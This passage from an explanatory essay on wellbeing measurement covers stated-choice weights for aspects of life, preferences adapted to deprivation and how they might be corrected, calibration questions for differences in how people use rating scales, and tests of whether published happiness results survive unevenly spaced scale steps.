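| Decision | Choice and expected happiness disagreed | Most common disagreement |
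|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 5% | No clear pattern |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 17% | Family happier, chose the money: 12% |
| More sleep or more income | 24% | Sleep happier, chose the income: 23% |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 25% | Sociable college happier, chose the selective one: 22% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 38% | Passion happier, chose the practical career: 35% |

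The researchers included the fruit as a check on the method, because it is hard to see what besides happiness could matter in that choice. In the other rows, most of the disagreement ran in one direction, which careless answers can't easily explain. A bigger worry is that people who hear two similar questions together may think they should give different answers. When separate groups answered only one question each, the average gap between choice and expected happiness fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so asking people both questions probably caused some of the disagreement but not most of it.

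Even so, expected happiness was easily the best predictor of what the students chose, explaining 38% of the variation by itself. Eleven other aspects of life together explained 21%, and adding them to happiness raised the total only to 41%. After happiness, the aspects that mattered most were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status. The Denver patients' choices disagreed less often with life satisfaction than with happiness (11% against 17%).

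These choices were all imaginary, but in 2014 the same four researchers published a study of a real one. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The rankings go to a national matching system that largely determines where the students spend the next several years, and the students had usually visited the hospitals. The researchers compared each student's ranking with how happy and how satisfied the student expected to be at each hospital. The rankings and the expectations implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as a hospital's prestige and the rest of the student's life. Expected life satisfaction and ladder ratings again matched the students' choices more closely than expected happiness did.

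People who choose an option that will make them less happy may be making a mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues have argued that people who are trying to be sensible give too much weight to things they can count, such as salary, and too little to how they will feel. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes the other possibility, that the choices are fine and researchers have misread what people want. The studies can't show which explanation is right. A student who takes a practical career might be overrating money, or she might want to support her parents and know that she will enjoy the work less.

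The gap matters because some economists use life satisfaction scores to price things like quiet. Suppose removing aircraft noise raises scores by 0.2 points and an extra £1,000 a year raises them by 0.1. Quiet then appears to be worth £2,000 a year. In all seven of the 2012 scenarios that involved money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. If money has twice as much weight in their choices as in their scores, they would pay only £1,000 a year for the quiet.

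### From trade-offs to an index

Benjamin and colleagues concluded that a preference measure has to ask about more than happiness. In a summary for the World Economic Forum (2015), they doubted that Britain's four standard questions, or any other small set from the academic literature, could cover everything people care about. They proposed an index that combines many aspects of life, weighted by people's stated choices. They had set out the theory in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012).

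The largest application so far is by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*. Starting from a list of more than 2,000 aspects of life, they analysed 126, from "your physical health" to "you being a winner in life". American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, answered in sets of three aspects:

1. They rated each of the three over the past year, from 0 (lowest level possible) to 100 (highest level possible).
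2. They made six choices between pairs of these aspects. Each option changed one aspect by between 1 and 8 points, starting from the person's own rating, and left the rest of life as it was. An option might read "+4 from 58 to 62".
3. They could tick a box saying that a decision made no sense, for instance because the two aspects always go together.

The choices reveal relative marginal utilities. The marginal utility of an aspect is how much a person values one more point of it, given what they already have. If M is marginal utility and Δw is the number of points on offer, a person should choose aspect j over aspect k when

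M_j × Δw_j > M_k × Δw_k

An invented respondent, Maya, shows how this works. She rates her health at 55, her friendships at 70 and her free time at 40, and then makes four choices:

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Maya's choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health +2 | Free time +5 | Health | A point of health is worth more than 2.5 points of free time |
| Health +2 | Free time +7 | Free time | A point of health is worth less than 3.5 points of free time |
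| Friendships +4 | Free time +6 | Friendships | A point of friendships is worth more than 1.5 points of free time |
| Friendships +2 | Free time +5 | Free time | A point of friendships is worth less than 2.5 points of free time |

If a point of free time counts as 1, a point of friendships is worth about 2 and a point of health about 3. These are the weights for Maya's index. A year later her health has risen by 4 points, her free time has fallen by 3 and her friendships have fallen by 2. The change in her index is

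3 × 4 − 1 × 3 − 2 × 2 = +5

so by her own standards the year's changes are worth about 5 extra points of free time. With equal weights the index would have changed by 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and she would seem to be worse off.

In practice, people sometimes contradict themselves. The researchers therefore assumed that people are more likely to choose the more valuable option when the ratio between the two values is larger, and they estimated how consistently each person chose. More consistent people had more influence on the estimates.

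Maya's weights are valid only near her present situation. If her free time fell to 5, she would probably value another point of it much more. A low weight therefore doesn't mean something is unimportant. Someone who always has enough to eat may put little weight on a small change in food security, but would give up almost anything to avoid starving.

The problem in the Anna and Ben example also applies to this index. It can show that Maya's life has changed in a way she prefers, but if her index rises by 5 and her brother's by 10, that doesn't show that he gained more, because each index has its own unit.

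#### Whose weights

A personal index needs many answers from each person. The final estimates in the May 2025 version of *What Do People Want?* used 574,282 choices by 896 people, or about 640 each. No statistical office could ask for that many, so it would have to use weights estimated from other people's answers. Whether Maya's year counts as a good one might then depend on strangers' priorities, which the preference theory was meant to prevent.

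Knowing someone's age, sex and income would reveal little about how their priorities differ from the average, so answers from similar people are of limited help in estimating them. Benjamin and colleagues found that preferences differed widely between individuals but hardly at all between men and women, or between people with more and less education or income. Parents and people with partners did give more weight to family, and older people gave more to physical health. Pooling answers also assumes that people mean similar things by a point on the scale, which the same research group has tried to check with calibration questions.

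### What people said they wanted most

In the May 2025 version, one point of "your children's health" was worth 67 times as much as one point of the average aspect (the geometric mean of all 126). This estimate uses only parents' choices. Most other aspects near the top, which concerned family, money and health, were worth 5 to 20 times the average. Life satisfaction was worth about twice the average, and social status and global public goods were near the bottom.

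The ranking is more credible than the figure of 67, which comes from linking many smaller comparisons and from the model's assumptions about how often people err. No question offered more than 8 points of one thing against 1 point of another, so nobody ever turned down 60 points of anything for one point of their child's health. The figure is good evidence that parents put their children's health far above most other things, but it is much weaker evidence of exactly how far above they put it.

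The researchers have since revised the paper. The new abstract reports a sample of 896 people and over half a million choices, and puts family, money and health first, "not necessarily in this order". It describes happiness, life satisfaction, the ladder and meaning as all important, though less valuable at the margin. The researchers were more critical in the May 2025 version, where they suggested that theories of wellbeing may overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction. The revision also gives a range of estimates, depending on the correction for people's wish to look good, so the figures of 67 and 2 apply only to the earlier analysis.

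The low value people placed on life satisfaction is a weaker objection to using it than it seems, because they had to imagine being one point more satisfied while their health, family and finances stayed exactly the same. Supporters of life satisfaction questions want the score because it normally rises when those things improve. Someone might pay very little to move the needle on a petrol gauge and still want the gauge. The result does count against the view that people want the other things only for the sake of feeling satisfied, because health and money should then be worth nothing extra once satisfaction is fixed.

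#### Wanting to look good

Few parents would want to admit in a survey that they would trade their child's health for a higher income than their neighbours'. To see how much such reluctance affected the results, the researchers asked people whether someone would downplay wanting each aspect because openly wanting it might look bad. In the May 2025 version, the answers explained 15% of the variation in the logarithms of the aspects' estimated values. Correcting for them left the ranking almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

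The correction could change the sizes much more. The statistical relationship predicts that the least embarrassing thing to want would be worth about 15 times as much as the most embarrassing one. But some of that difference is probably real, since people may approve of caring about children's health because nearly everyone cares about it. Removing the whole difference would then overcorrect, so the revised paper treats the fully corrected estimates as one end of a range. People also gave low values to some admirable things, such as "you feeling generous", which came 107th out of 126 in the May 2025 version.

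#### Units

Whether people value watermelons more than grapes depends on whether one counts pieces of fruit or kilograms, and comparing aspects of wellbeing by the point has the same problem. One point of children's health may bring to mind a cold or a serious illness, while one point of status may bring to mind almost nothing. The researchers also tried using the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings of each aspect vary, as the unit. This hardly changed the order (the rank correlation in the May 2025 version was 0.992), because the aspects differ in value far more than they differ in spread. But for each aspect the new unit is only a multiple of the old one, so if parents overreact to the words "your children's health", they will do so in either unit.

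#### Overlap

The list includes overlapping aspects, such as "the happiness of your family", "the overall well-being of your family" and "the overall well-being of you and your family". The overlap does no harm when the aim is to value each aspect separately. The researchers compare this to pricing bags of fruit, where each bag can have a correct price even though the bags contain different mixtures of bananas and oranges. Overlap becomes a problem when someone adds the aspects up. If Maya's son recovers from an illness, all three ratings may rise, and an index that includes all three would count the recovery three times. An index therefore needs a shorter list with little overlap, and someone has to decide what to leave out.

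Concern for family can also cause double counting between people, as it does with life evaluations. For public aspects such as clean air or trust in the courts, the survey was designed to screen out concern for other people. Respondents were asked to imagine moving with their loved ones to one of two copies of the Earth, in instructions reproduced in *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Both copies will continue to exist whichever one the person chooses, and the choice won't affect anyone already living there. This setup excludes concern for people like Parfit's stranger but deliberately keeps concern for loved ones.

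#### Whether stated choices are honest guides

Simpler questions gave similar answers. People's ratings of each aspect's importance correlated at 0.84 with the logarithms of the estimated values in the May 2025 version, and asking how much they would give up for it raised the correlation to 0.93. This suggests that people understood the trade-offs, but it doesn't show that they would act on them, since both sets of answers record only what people said.

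Evidence from shopping is moderately encouraging. Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder found in 2004 that people exaggerated how much they would pay for a steak when no money was involved, but not how much extra they would pay for a better one. An index needs these differences in value. But people buy steaks regularly and have much less practice trading their sense of purpose for their mental health.

### Where preferences mislead

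Even honest and consistent choices may be a poor guide to what is good for the chooser.

#### Errors in predicting feelings

When people choose a job or a partner partly for how it will make them feel, they have to predict their feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues compared university lecturers awaiting a decision on tenure, a permanent post, with lecturers who already knew their result. Those still waiting expected that getting tenure would make them much happier in the following years. Among those who knew their result, lecturers who had got tenure and those who had not were about equally happy.

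Gilbert thinks people make this error because they overlook how well they will make sense of bad news and get used to it. But some of the error may come from the questions. In 2012 Linda Levine, Heather Lench and colleagues pointed out that people asked to predict their feelings tend to predict how they will feel about the event, but are later asked how they feel in general. A lecturer may correctly predict that thinking about the refusal will still hurt, yet spend most days thinking about other things.

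Present feelings distort real purchases too. Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang found in 2007 that people who had ordered winter clothes on colder days were more likely to return them. They seem to have bought for that day's weather rather than for the rest of the winter. A researcher who counted only the orders would have overestimated how much they wanted the clothes.

#### Choices that depend on presentation

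Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that changed how employees joined its pension plan. Earlier recruits had to sign up, and 49% took part. Later recruits were enrolled unless they opted out, and 86% took part, although the plan was much the same and leaving it took little effort. Many of these employees would evidently have saved under one arrangement but not the other. Their choices therefore support conflicting conclusions about whether they prefer to save, and observing more employees make the same choices wouldn't show which conclusion is right.

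Stated preferences can also depend on whether a choice involves a gain or a loss, because people often mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. *What Do People Want?* randomly assigned some sets of choices to be about gains and others about losses. Averaging over both gives a usable number but doesn't remove the difference between the two preferences.

#### Preferences adapted to deprivation

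In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as his model of an adaptive preference. The fox stops wanting the grapes because it can't have them, through a process it neither notices nor controls. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might.

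The economist Amartya Sen argued that adaptation makes preferences and happiness unreliable for judging the lives of the very poor, who often learn to expect little in order to keep going. One of his examples comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, whose position in society was much worse. Sen thought it far more likely that the widows had stopped regarding poor health as something to complain about than that they were healthier.

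The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The men learned to mould bricks, which paid better, while the women went on carrying them. Jayamma didn't protest, because she saw no prospect of anything else. She had never thought of wanting a promotion, so if her employer offered training to women, a preference index would register hardly any benefit to her until her preferences changed.

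Researchers need not discount every preference that people adjust to their circumstances. Someone who gives up football after an injury and comes to love chess has adapted too, and there is nothing wrong with her love of chess. Elster's test is how the preference arose, but a survey can rarely find that out, and some people resign themselves to a bad situation deliberately. Nussbaum instead uses a list of things every person should be able to do and be, including having good health and working on equal terms with others. Her list gives a clear answer in Jayamma's case, but it is an objective standard, so using it gives up much of the reason for measuring preferences.

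### Correcting preferences

The usual fix is to count what a person would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Harsanyi, who defended the individual's own wants as the final standard, also made this correction and called the corrected wants a person's "true" preferences. The philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his uninformed self to drink clear fluids, so on this view clear fluids are better for him.

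In simple cases, researchers can find people who already have the information. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues reported in 2015 that ordinary American shoppers chose a national brand of headache remedy over an equivalent store brand 26% of the time, while pharmacists did so only 9% of the time. We can reasonably conclude that many shoppers would switch if they knew what pharmacists know. Nobody has the same expertise about whether Maya should have a second child. Even parents lack it, because having children may have changed what they want.

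Information doesn't always undo adaptation, either. Jayamma could learn exactly what brick moulders earn and still not want the job. Anyone who says she would want it if she were fully rational has to decide what a rational person in her position would want, and is likely to rely on their own values in deciding.

#### The missing rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a deeper objection in 2016. They argued that economists who correct preferences picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the agent has consistent preferences that are distorted by limited attention, poor memory or weak will, and the economist's job is to recover them by removing the distortions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden saw no psychological evidence that such preferences exist.

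Their example is Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front. If one of these choices is an error, there should be something Joe has got wrong. But he may know all about cake and fruit and make no mistake in his reasoning. Whichever he sees first looks more appealing to him. Giving him perfect memory, attention and self-control needn't change that, because good reasoning doesn't determine how tasty a cake looks.

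This seems right about Joe and much less so about Lonnie. Lonnie has a false belief about what milk will do, and correcting it doesn't require a hidden set of complete and consistent preferences. The objection is therefore best understood as limiting the repair to cases where researchers can point to a specific mistake of fact or reasoning. Correction fails when someone's preference depends on the presentation and no mistake explains why. The pension plan probably included both employees who misunderstood the form and employees who had no settled view about saving.

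#### Counting only consistent choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule in 2009 that doesn't assume an inner agent. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the options are presented. Suppose an employee saves when her employer enrols her automatically but doesn't when she has to sign up. Either way, she always rejects a second plan that is identical except for its higher fees. The cheaper plan is then better for her than the expensive one. The rule doesn't rank joining the cheaper plan against not saving at all, because her choice between them depends on how enrolment works.

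The method's main attraction is that researchers using it don't invent a preference where people's choices conflict. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky likewise allow that even people's properly informed judgements may not fit any coherent set of preferences. But researchers often can't use the rule to rank the options in the decisions that matter most. The more ways of presenting a choice they test, the more conflicts they are likely to find, and the fewer options they can rank.

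Bernheim and Rangel let researchers discard choices that rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding. If the employee thought the pension form was about dental insurance, researchers can ignore her failure to sign it. Discarding such choices leaves fewer options unranked, but researchers must again decide what counts as a mistake.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives money values as ranges. Suppose a resident would pay at most £40 a year for a new park, but once it existed would want at least £120 a year to give it up. Under the rule, the park makes her better off if it costs her £30 a year and worse off if it costs her £150. At £80 her choices conflict, so the rule doesn't determine whether she is better off with the park or without it.

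## Checking that the numbers mean the same across people and along the scale

When people rate their feelings or their lives as a whole, they may use the scale differently from one another, and the steps on the scale may be unequal. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, if everyone rated all their good years 8 or 9 in the same way, the same score would still mean the same state for everyone, but a one-point difference would mean more at some points on the scale than at others.

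### The shifter and the stretcher

Suppose the wellbeing of two people, A and B, rises from 40 to 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A reports the true value, while B reports 30 plus half of it.

| | True value | A's report | B's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| After | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Gain | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Before the improvement, B looks 10 points better off than A, although they are equally well off. Afterwards, B seems to have gained only half as much. Two numbers describe a person's reporting function. The shifter (30 for B) raises or lowers all of a person's answers by the same amount. The stretcher (0.5 for B) is the number of points a person's answer changes when their wellbeing changes by one point. A has a shifter of 0 and a stretcher of 1.

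Comparing B's two answers with each other removes the shifter, because the 30 is in both of them:

(30 + 0.5 × 60) − (30 + 0.5 × 40) = 0.5 × 20 = 10

Economists who follow the same people over several years use fixed effects, which give each person their own baseline in the analysis. But the degree to which a person stretches the scale multiplies the change itself, so it doesn't cancel, and B's gain still looks half as large as A's.

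This does little harm if people like B are equally common in every group a researcher compares. But suppose a clinic helps its younger and older patients equally, and the older ones tend to answer like B. The clinic would conclude that its treatment works only half as well for them, and following each patient over time wouldn't correct the mistake.

Random assignment balances scale use between the treatment and control groups at the start of a trial, but Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, point out two remaining problems. People who use a wider range of the scale to report the same differences in wellbeing count for more in the average effect, which distorts it if they also benefit more or less than others. The treatment may also change how people use the scale, as therapy might if it taught patients to expect more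 from life.

Scale use may differ between countries too. Fernanda Márquez-Padilla and Jorge Álvarez found in 2018 that countries' average wellbeing scores are related to the pass marks in their schools. One explanation is that people learn at school what counts as a good number and use it when they rate their lives.

### Rating an imaginary person

To correct B's answers, researchers need A and B to rate something that is the same for both. Ratings of other parts of their own lives don't work, because someone who gives high scores to her health, job and marriage may be a generous rater or may have a good life.

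An older solution is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person. For example, a vignette might say that Maria has a steady job and close friends, but her back hurts most days. If respondent A rates Maria's life at 40 and respondent B rates it at 50, a researcher can treat B's 50 as equivalent to A's 40. Gary King and colleagues set out the method in 2004, and Arie Kapteyn and colleagues later proposed it for wellbeing surveys.

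But A and B may be imagining different Marias. The description leaves out her marriage, her savings and almost everything else, and people may fill the gaps with details from their own lives. They may also differ in how well they can imagine living with back pain. Deaton, who raised these objections in 2011, noted that researchers can test the method, because it implies that someone whose situation is exactly like Maria's should give her the same rating as themselves. If people rate Maria differently because they picture different lives, a researcher who attributes the difference to how they use the scale will "correct" answers that were already comparable.

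### Calibration questions

Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz, Kimball and Zhou therefore added questions that left people less to imagine. In one, respondents see three grey circles and rate how dark each is, from 0 to 100. In others, they rate how curvy some lines are, or how large a region is on the map of a fictional continent. For these "calibration questions", the researchers chose properties that have no everyday unit and that people are unlikely to consider good or bad. They also included vignettes on fairly narrow subjects, such as how well someone can remember things.

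The method works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers average everyone's answers to each calibration question. Suppose three circles get averages of 20, 50 and 80.
2. They compare each person's answers with those averages. If B answers 40, 55 and 70, the line that fits is 30 plus half the average, so B has a shifter of 30 and a stretcher of 0.5.
3. They assume that B rates life in the same way as circles. If B reports a life satisfaction of 70, the average person in B's state would report (70 − 30)/0.5 = 80.

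Step 3 is too unreliable to use on individuals. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical error in a person's estimated stretcher was 0.27. If B's stretcher were estimated at 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the shifter stayed at 30, the corrected score would be 160 on a scale that ends at 100. The researchers instead correct statistics for the whole sample, such as averages, variances and regression coefficients, which doesn't require dividing by anyone's estimated stretcher.

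The method also works only if people perceive each calibration question the same way and use the scale for it as they do for their own wellbeing. Both conditions are hard to satisfy at once. People probably see a grey circle in much the same way, but they may use the scale differently for circles than for their own lives. With a vignette, they are more likely to use the scale as they do for their own lives, but less likely to picture the same thing.

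#### How much people differ

Benjamin and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Of the 5,970 people who finished the survey, 3,358 answered the demographic questions and passed strict quality checks. They answered 9 visual questions and 9 vignettes, and rated 33 aspects of their own lives.

Their scale use differed a great deal. With the average stretcher set at 1, about 95% of people had a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6, so an identical improvement could produce four times as large a change in one person's answers as in another's. The shifter had a standard deviation of about 8 points. (The researchers measured it near 60 on the scale instead of at 0, because people with small stretchers start high and the two numbers would otherwise be hard to separate.)

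Age, income, education and the other characteristics in the survey explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% in stretchers, so most of these differences were between people with similar characteristics. This is reassuring for comparisons between large groups, where individual differences mostly average out.

A follow-up survey tested whether people use response scales the same way across subjects, with 701 people answering 388 calibration questions on 60 subjects. About three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all the questions. Questions about circles can therefore help to correct ratings of life satisfaction, but such a correction leaves out the two fifths that are specific to a subject. The common share rose to about three quarters when the researchers kept only vignettes about people's own lives and surroundings. People may use the scale more consistently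 for such subjects, or they may have been projecting their own situation into all of the vignettes.

The way people use the scale also changes over time. When 2,472 of the original respondents answered the 18 questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 89% of the variation in stretchers had persisted but only 55% of the variation in shifters. Fixed effects, which compare people with themselves, remove only the part of the shifter that stays the same, so they correct for less of the difference in scale use than economists usually assume.

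#### Which results changed

The correction barely affected some results and greatly affected others:

| Result on the 0 to 100 scale | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| Difference in life satisfaction associated with being married | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Difference in freedom from anxiety associated with being married | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Difference in freedom from anxiety for each step up in religious attendance | 1.8 | 0.9 |
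| Variance of life satisfaction | 662 | 274 |

The anxiety results changed more than the life satisfaction results because the answers lie on a different part of the scale. Life satisfaction averaged close to 70, where different groups gave similar answers to the calibration questions. Freedom from anxiety averaged 54, where the groups' answers diverged. For example, people who attended religious services more often also gave higher ratings to the circles and vignettes, so part of their apparent calm was only a habit of choosing higher numbers.

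The fall in the variance means that people's life satisfaction varies much less than their raw answers do. Only about a fifth of the reduction came from correcting for differences in scale use, and the rest came from correcting for random error. The correction for error is rough because the researchers had to assume that people make errors of the same size when rating their lives as when rating circles and vignettes. On these figures, researchers who express effects in standard deviations of the raw scores would understate them by a factor of about 1.5.

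As a check, the researchers repeated Oswald's comparison of how tall people feel with how tall they are. If the two differed only because of scale use and random error, the corrected slope (with both variables in standard deviations) would be 1. The correction raised the slope from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. This is good evidence that the method removes some distortion in people's reports, though part of the improvement must come from removing random error, which would raise the slope even if everyone used the scale identically.

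Two wellbeing researchers, Alberto Prati and Caspar Kaiser (of Kaiser and Lepinteur), evaluated the paper in November 2025. Both gave it 95 out of 100 overall, according to *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), a page by The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews. Prati's main concern is the survey space that calibration questions take up. A large survey might have room for two or three, and nobody knows how well the correction works with so few. He suspects that the same problem has kept vignettes out of large surveys for twenty years. The paper's authors replied that they would consider this concern in particular as they revise the paper. The new version will add data from a large representative American sample.

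Kaiser (2026), commenting on the paper, asked for a comparison with HOPIT, the standard statistical model for vignettes, and for tests in other countries and in more traditional surveys. He also suggested repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If the results stayed the same, people probably do perceive the questions alike. He thinks the most important finding, though the paper doesn't emphasise it, is how little the life satisfaction results changed. If that holds elsewhere, it is good news for most published research. So far, the result covers only comparisons among American online workers, and a ranking of countries could still depend heavily on how people use the scale.

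### Adaptation or a change of standard

After a major event such as a serious illness, people's ratings of their lives often fall and then partly recover. The usual explanation is that people adapt to their new situation and their lives really do get better again. Heather Lacey and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that people might instead have changed how they use the scale.

Suppose Daniel rates his life at 8 out of 10 before an accident leaves him unable to walk. A month after the accident he rates it at 4, and two years later at 7. He may have found new work and new pleasures, so that his life is nearly as good as before. Or he may have changed what he means by a 10, from the best life he could imagine to the best life he can expect in a wheelchair. By his old standard, his life might still be a 5. If so, a researcher who takes the 7 at face value will put the lasting loss at one point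 instead of three.

Whether a new standard makes the 7 wrong depends on what we want to measure. If wellbeing consists of feelings, and Daniel's days still feel as bad as a 5 used to indicate, the 7 is misleading. On a life satisfaction theory, his sincere judgement by the new standard may be how well his life is now going, as it was for the person who learned to be content in a small flat. But if his judgement is the same and he has only become more willing to give high numbers, the 7 is wrong on any theory. Quality-of-life researchers call all such changes response shifts, and call a change in what the numbers mean "scale recalibration".

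One way to detect a change of standard is to ask Daniel now, two years on, how he would rate his life before the accident. If he says 8, his scale has probably stayed the same. If he says 10, it has moved, and his loss by today's standard is 3 points instead of 1. This method relies on his memory of a life he may have come to idealise. The scale also ends at 10, so he can't report a larger change.

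The same method can make a treatment look much better. In a hypothetical example from the forum post *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation*, therapy raises people's ratings from 5 to 5.5. Looking back, they say their earlier 5 should have been a 3, so their gain becomes 2.5 points instead of 0.5. Some patients may well have discovered how unhappy they used to be, but people who have put months of effort into therapy also have a reason to remember their earlier lives as worse than they were. So an estimate that grows fivefold because of one question about the past needs other evidence to support it.

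Researchers could also ask the same calibration questions before and after the event. If Daniel rates the same circles higher than he used to, he has changed how he uses numbers in general. But circles would not reveal a change that affects only his idea of a good life. A vignette about a man in a wheelchair might, but Daniel could also rate it differently because he now knows far more about such a life.

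A third approach is to use measures that depend less on standards. The U-index, the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant, compares Daniel's feelings with each other instead of with an ideal life. If his U-index returns to its old level, his feelings have probably adapted. If it stays high while his life satisfaction recovers, his standards have probably changed. These methods can fail in different ways, so agreement between them would be more convincing than any single result. Benjamin and colleagues call studying adaptation with corrected ratings an important task for future work.

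### When the steps are uneven

Calibration questions can put everyone on a common scale, but the steps on that scale may still be uneven. If everyone compressed the top of the scale in the same way, their answers about circles would agree perfectly, and the researcher would find no differences between people to correct.

*The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that most comparisons of average happiness are unsafe because surveys record only ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers usually number these 1, 2 and 3, but any other increasing numbers would fit the answers equally well. Unless one group is ahead at every step of the scale, some choice of numbers will reverse the ranking of the averages.

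Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 3, 55% of group A answer 3 and 45% answer 1, while everyone in group B answers 2. Group A has the higher average:

0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.1

If the ends stay at 1 and 3 but the middle answer is worth 2.2, because the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is larger than the next one, then group B's average becomes 2.2 while group A's stays at 2.1, and the ranking flips. This happens whenever the middle answer is worth more than 2.1.

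The flip is possible because each group is ahead at one of the steps:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered 2 or higher | 55% | 100% |
| Answered 3 | 55% | 0% |

If the unhappy 45% of group A had answered 2 instead of 1, both groups would have had 100% in the first row. Group A's percentage would then have been at least as high as group B's at every step, and no choice of numbers could have put group B ahead. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) took up Bond and Lang's challenge in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, and their work led to a similar test for regressions. For each step, a researcher estimates the effect of, say, unemployment on the chance of answering above it. If the effect has the same direction at every step, uneven spacing can't reverse it.

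A researcher could also compare medians, which don't depend on the spacing between answers. The median is 3 in group A and 2 in group B. But group A's median would still be 3 if the other 45% were nearly as happy as the rest, so it doesn't reflect how happy those people are, and a government may care about them most.

Statistical models with more structure don't avoid the problem. Economists often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that people choose an answer based on where they fall on it. The ranking of two groups is then safe only if their curves are exactly equally wide. If one curve is even slightly wider, that group has more people at both extremes, so stretching the top of the scale far enough favours it and stretching the bottom far enough counts against it.

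Bond and Lang tested nine well-known findings about happiness, including those on the effects of marriage, children and disability. None of the nine held without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. For instance, whether men have become happier relative to women depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail.

Two groups could also both answer "very happy" while one is much happier than the other. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked about life satisfaction on both a scale with a few fixed answers and a continuous scale. The two scales gave nearly identical regression results, so this problem seems minor.

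#### How uneven the steps would have to be

Bond and Lang are right about the logic, but they treat every spacing between the points on a scale as equally believable. They allow, for example, a spacing in which everyone from 0 to 9 is equally well off and only people at 10 are better off, though hardly anyone uses a scale like that.

Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore measure how far the spacing must depart from even steps before a result changes. They take the gaps between neighbouring answers, rescale them to add up to 1, and calculate what they call a cost:

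C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible)

Even spacing has a cost of 0, and a scale with a single jump has a cost of 1. In the example with groups A and B, even spacing gives two gaps of 0.5. When the middle answer is worth 2.1, where the two groups tie, the gaps are 0.55 and 0.45. Their standard deviation is 0.05, and the largest possible is 0.5, for gaps of 1 and 0, so the cost is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. One can think of this spacing as 10% non-linear because it mixes nine parts even spacing with one part single jump. A spacing with a cost slightly above 0.1 can put group B ahead.

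The formula penalizes an uneven gap equally wherever it falls on the scale, because the researchers had no evidence that people squeeze or stretch one part more than another. Two alternative formulas led to similar conclusions.

#### How people space the numbers

A cost of 0.1 is worrying only if people really space the answers that unevenly. In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States. After rating their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, people moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the eleven possible answers had been in their minds. The sliders started in random positions so that the screen didn't suggest even steps, and people had to spend at least a minute on the task.

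Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average cost was 0.17 after corrections for lack of effort and for people who said they had meant to make the steps equal. About 36% wanted perfectly even steps, roughly another third had a cost below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5. If everyone had left the sliders untouched, the average would have been about 0.3.

People may not know how they spaced the numbers when they answered, and the task could have made them invent a spacing. Other methods don't depend on the sliders:

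| Method | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Telling a random group to treat the steps as equal, and comparing their answers with other people's | 0.12 |
| Asking how large each gap felt | 0.12 |
| Comparing how tall people feel with their height | 0.14 |
| Comparing how heavy people feel with their weight | 0.17 and 0.24 in two surveys |

The first method works only if people follow the instruction, and the last two assume that people space their answers about bodies and about lives in the same way. But most of the results are close together, and all rule out perfectly even steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat costs from 0.15 to 0.20 as plausible.

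This range may be too pessimistic for group averages. People whose spacing is uneven seem to differ in how it is uneven, and these differences have little connection to age, sex or income. They should therefore partly cancel when a researcher averages many answers, leaving a common scale that is more evenly spaced than most people's own. Group A's lead is still not safe, because an unevenness of only 0.1 would erase it.

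#### What happens to published results

To find out how much this matters in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur reran the regressions in 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, which produced 28,522 estimates in the June 2026 version of their study. For each estimate, they searched for the least uneven spacing that would reverse its sign, for example by turning a harmful effect into a beneficial one.

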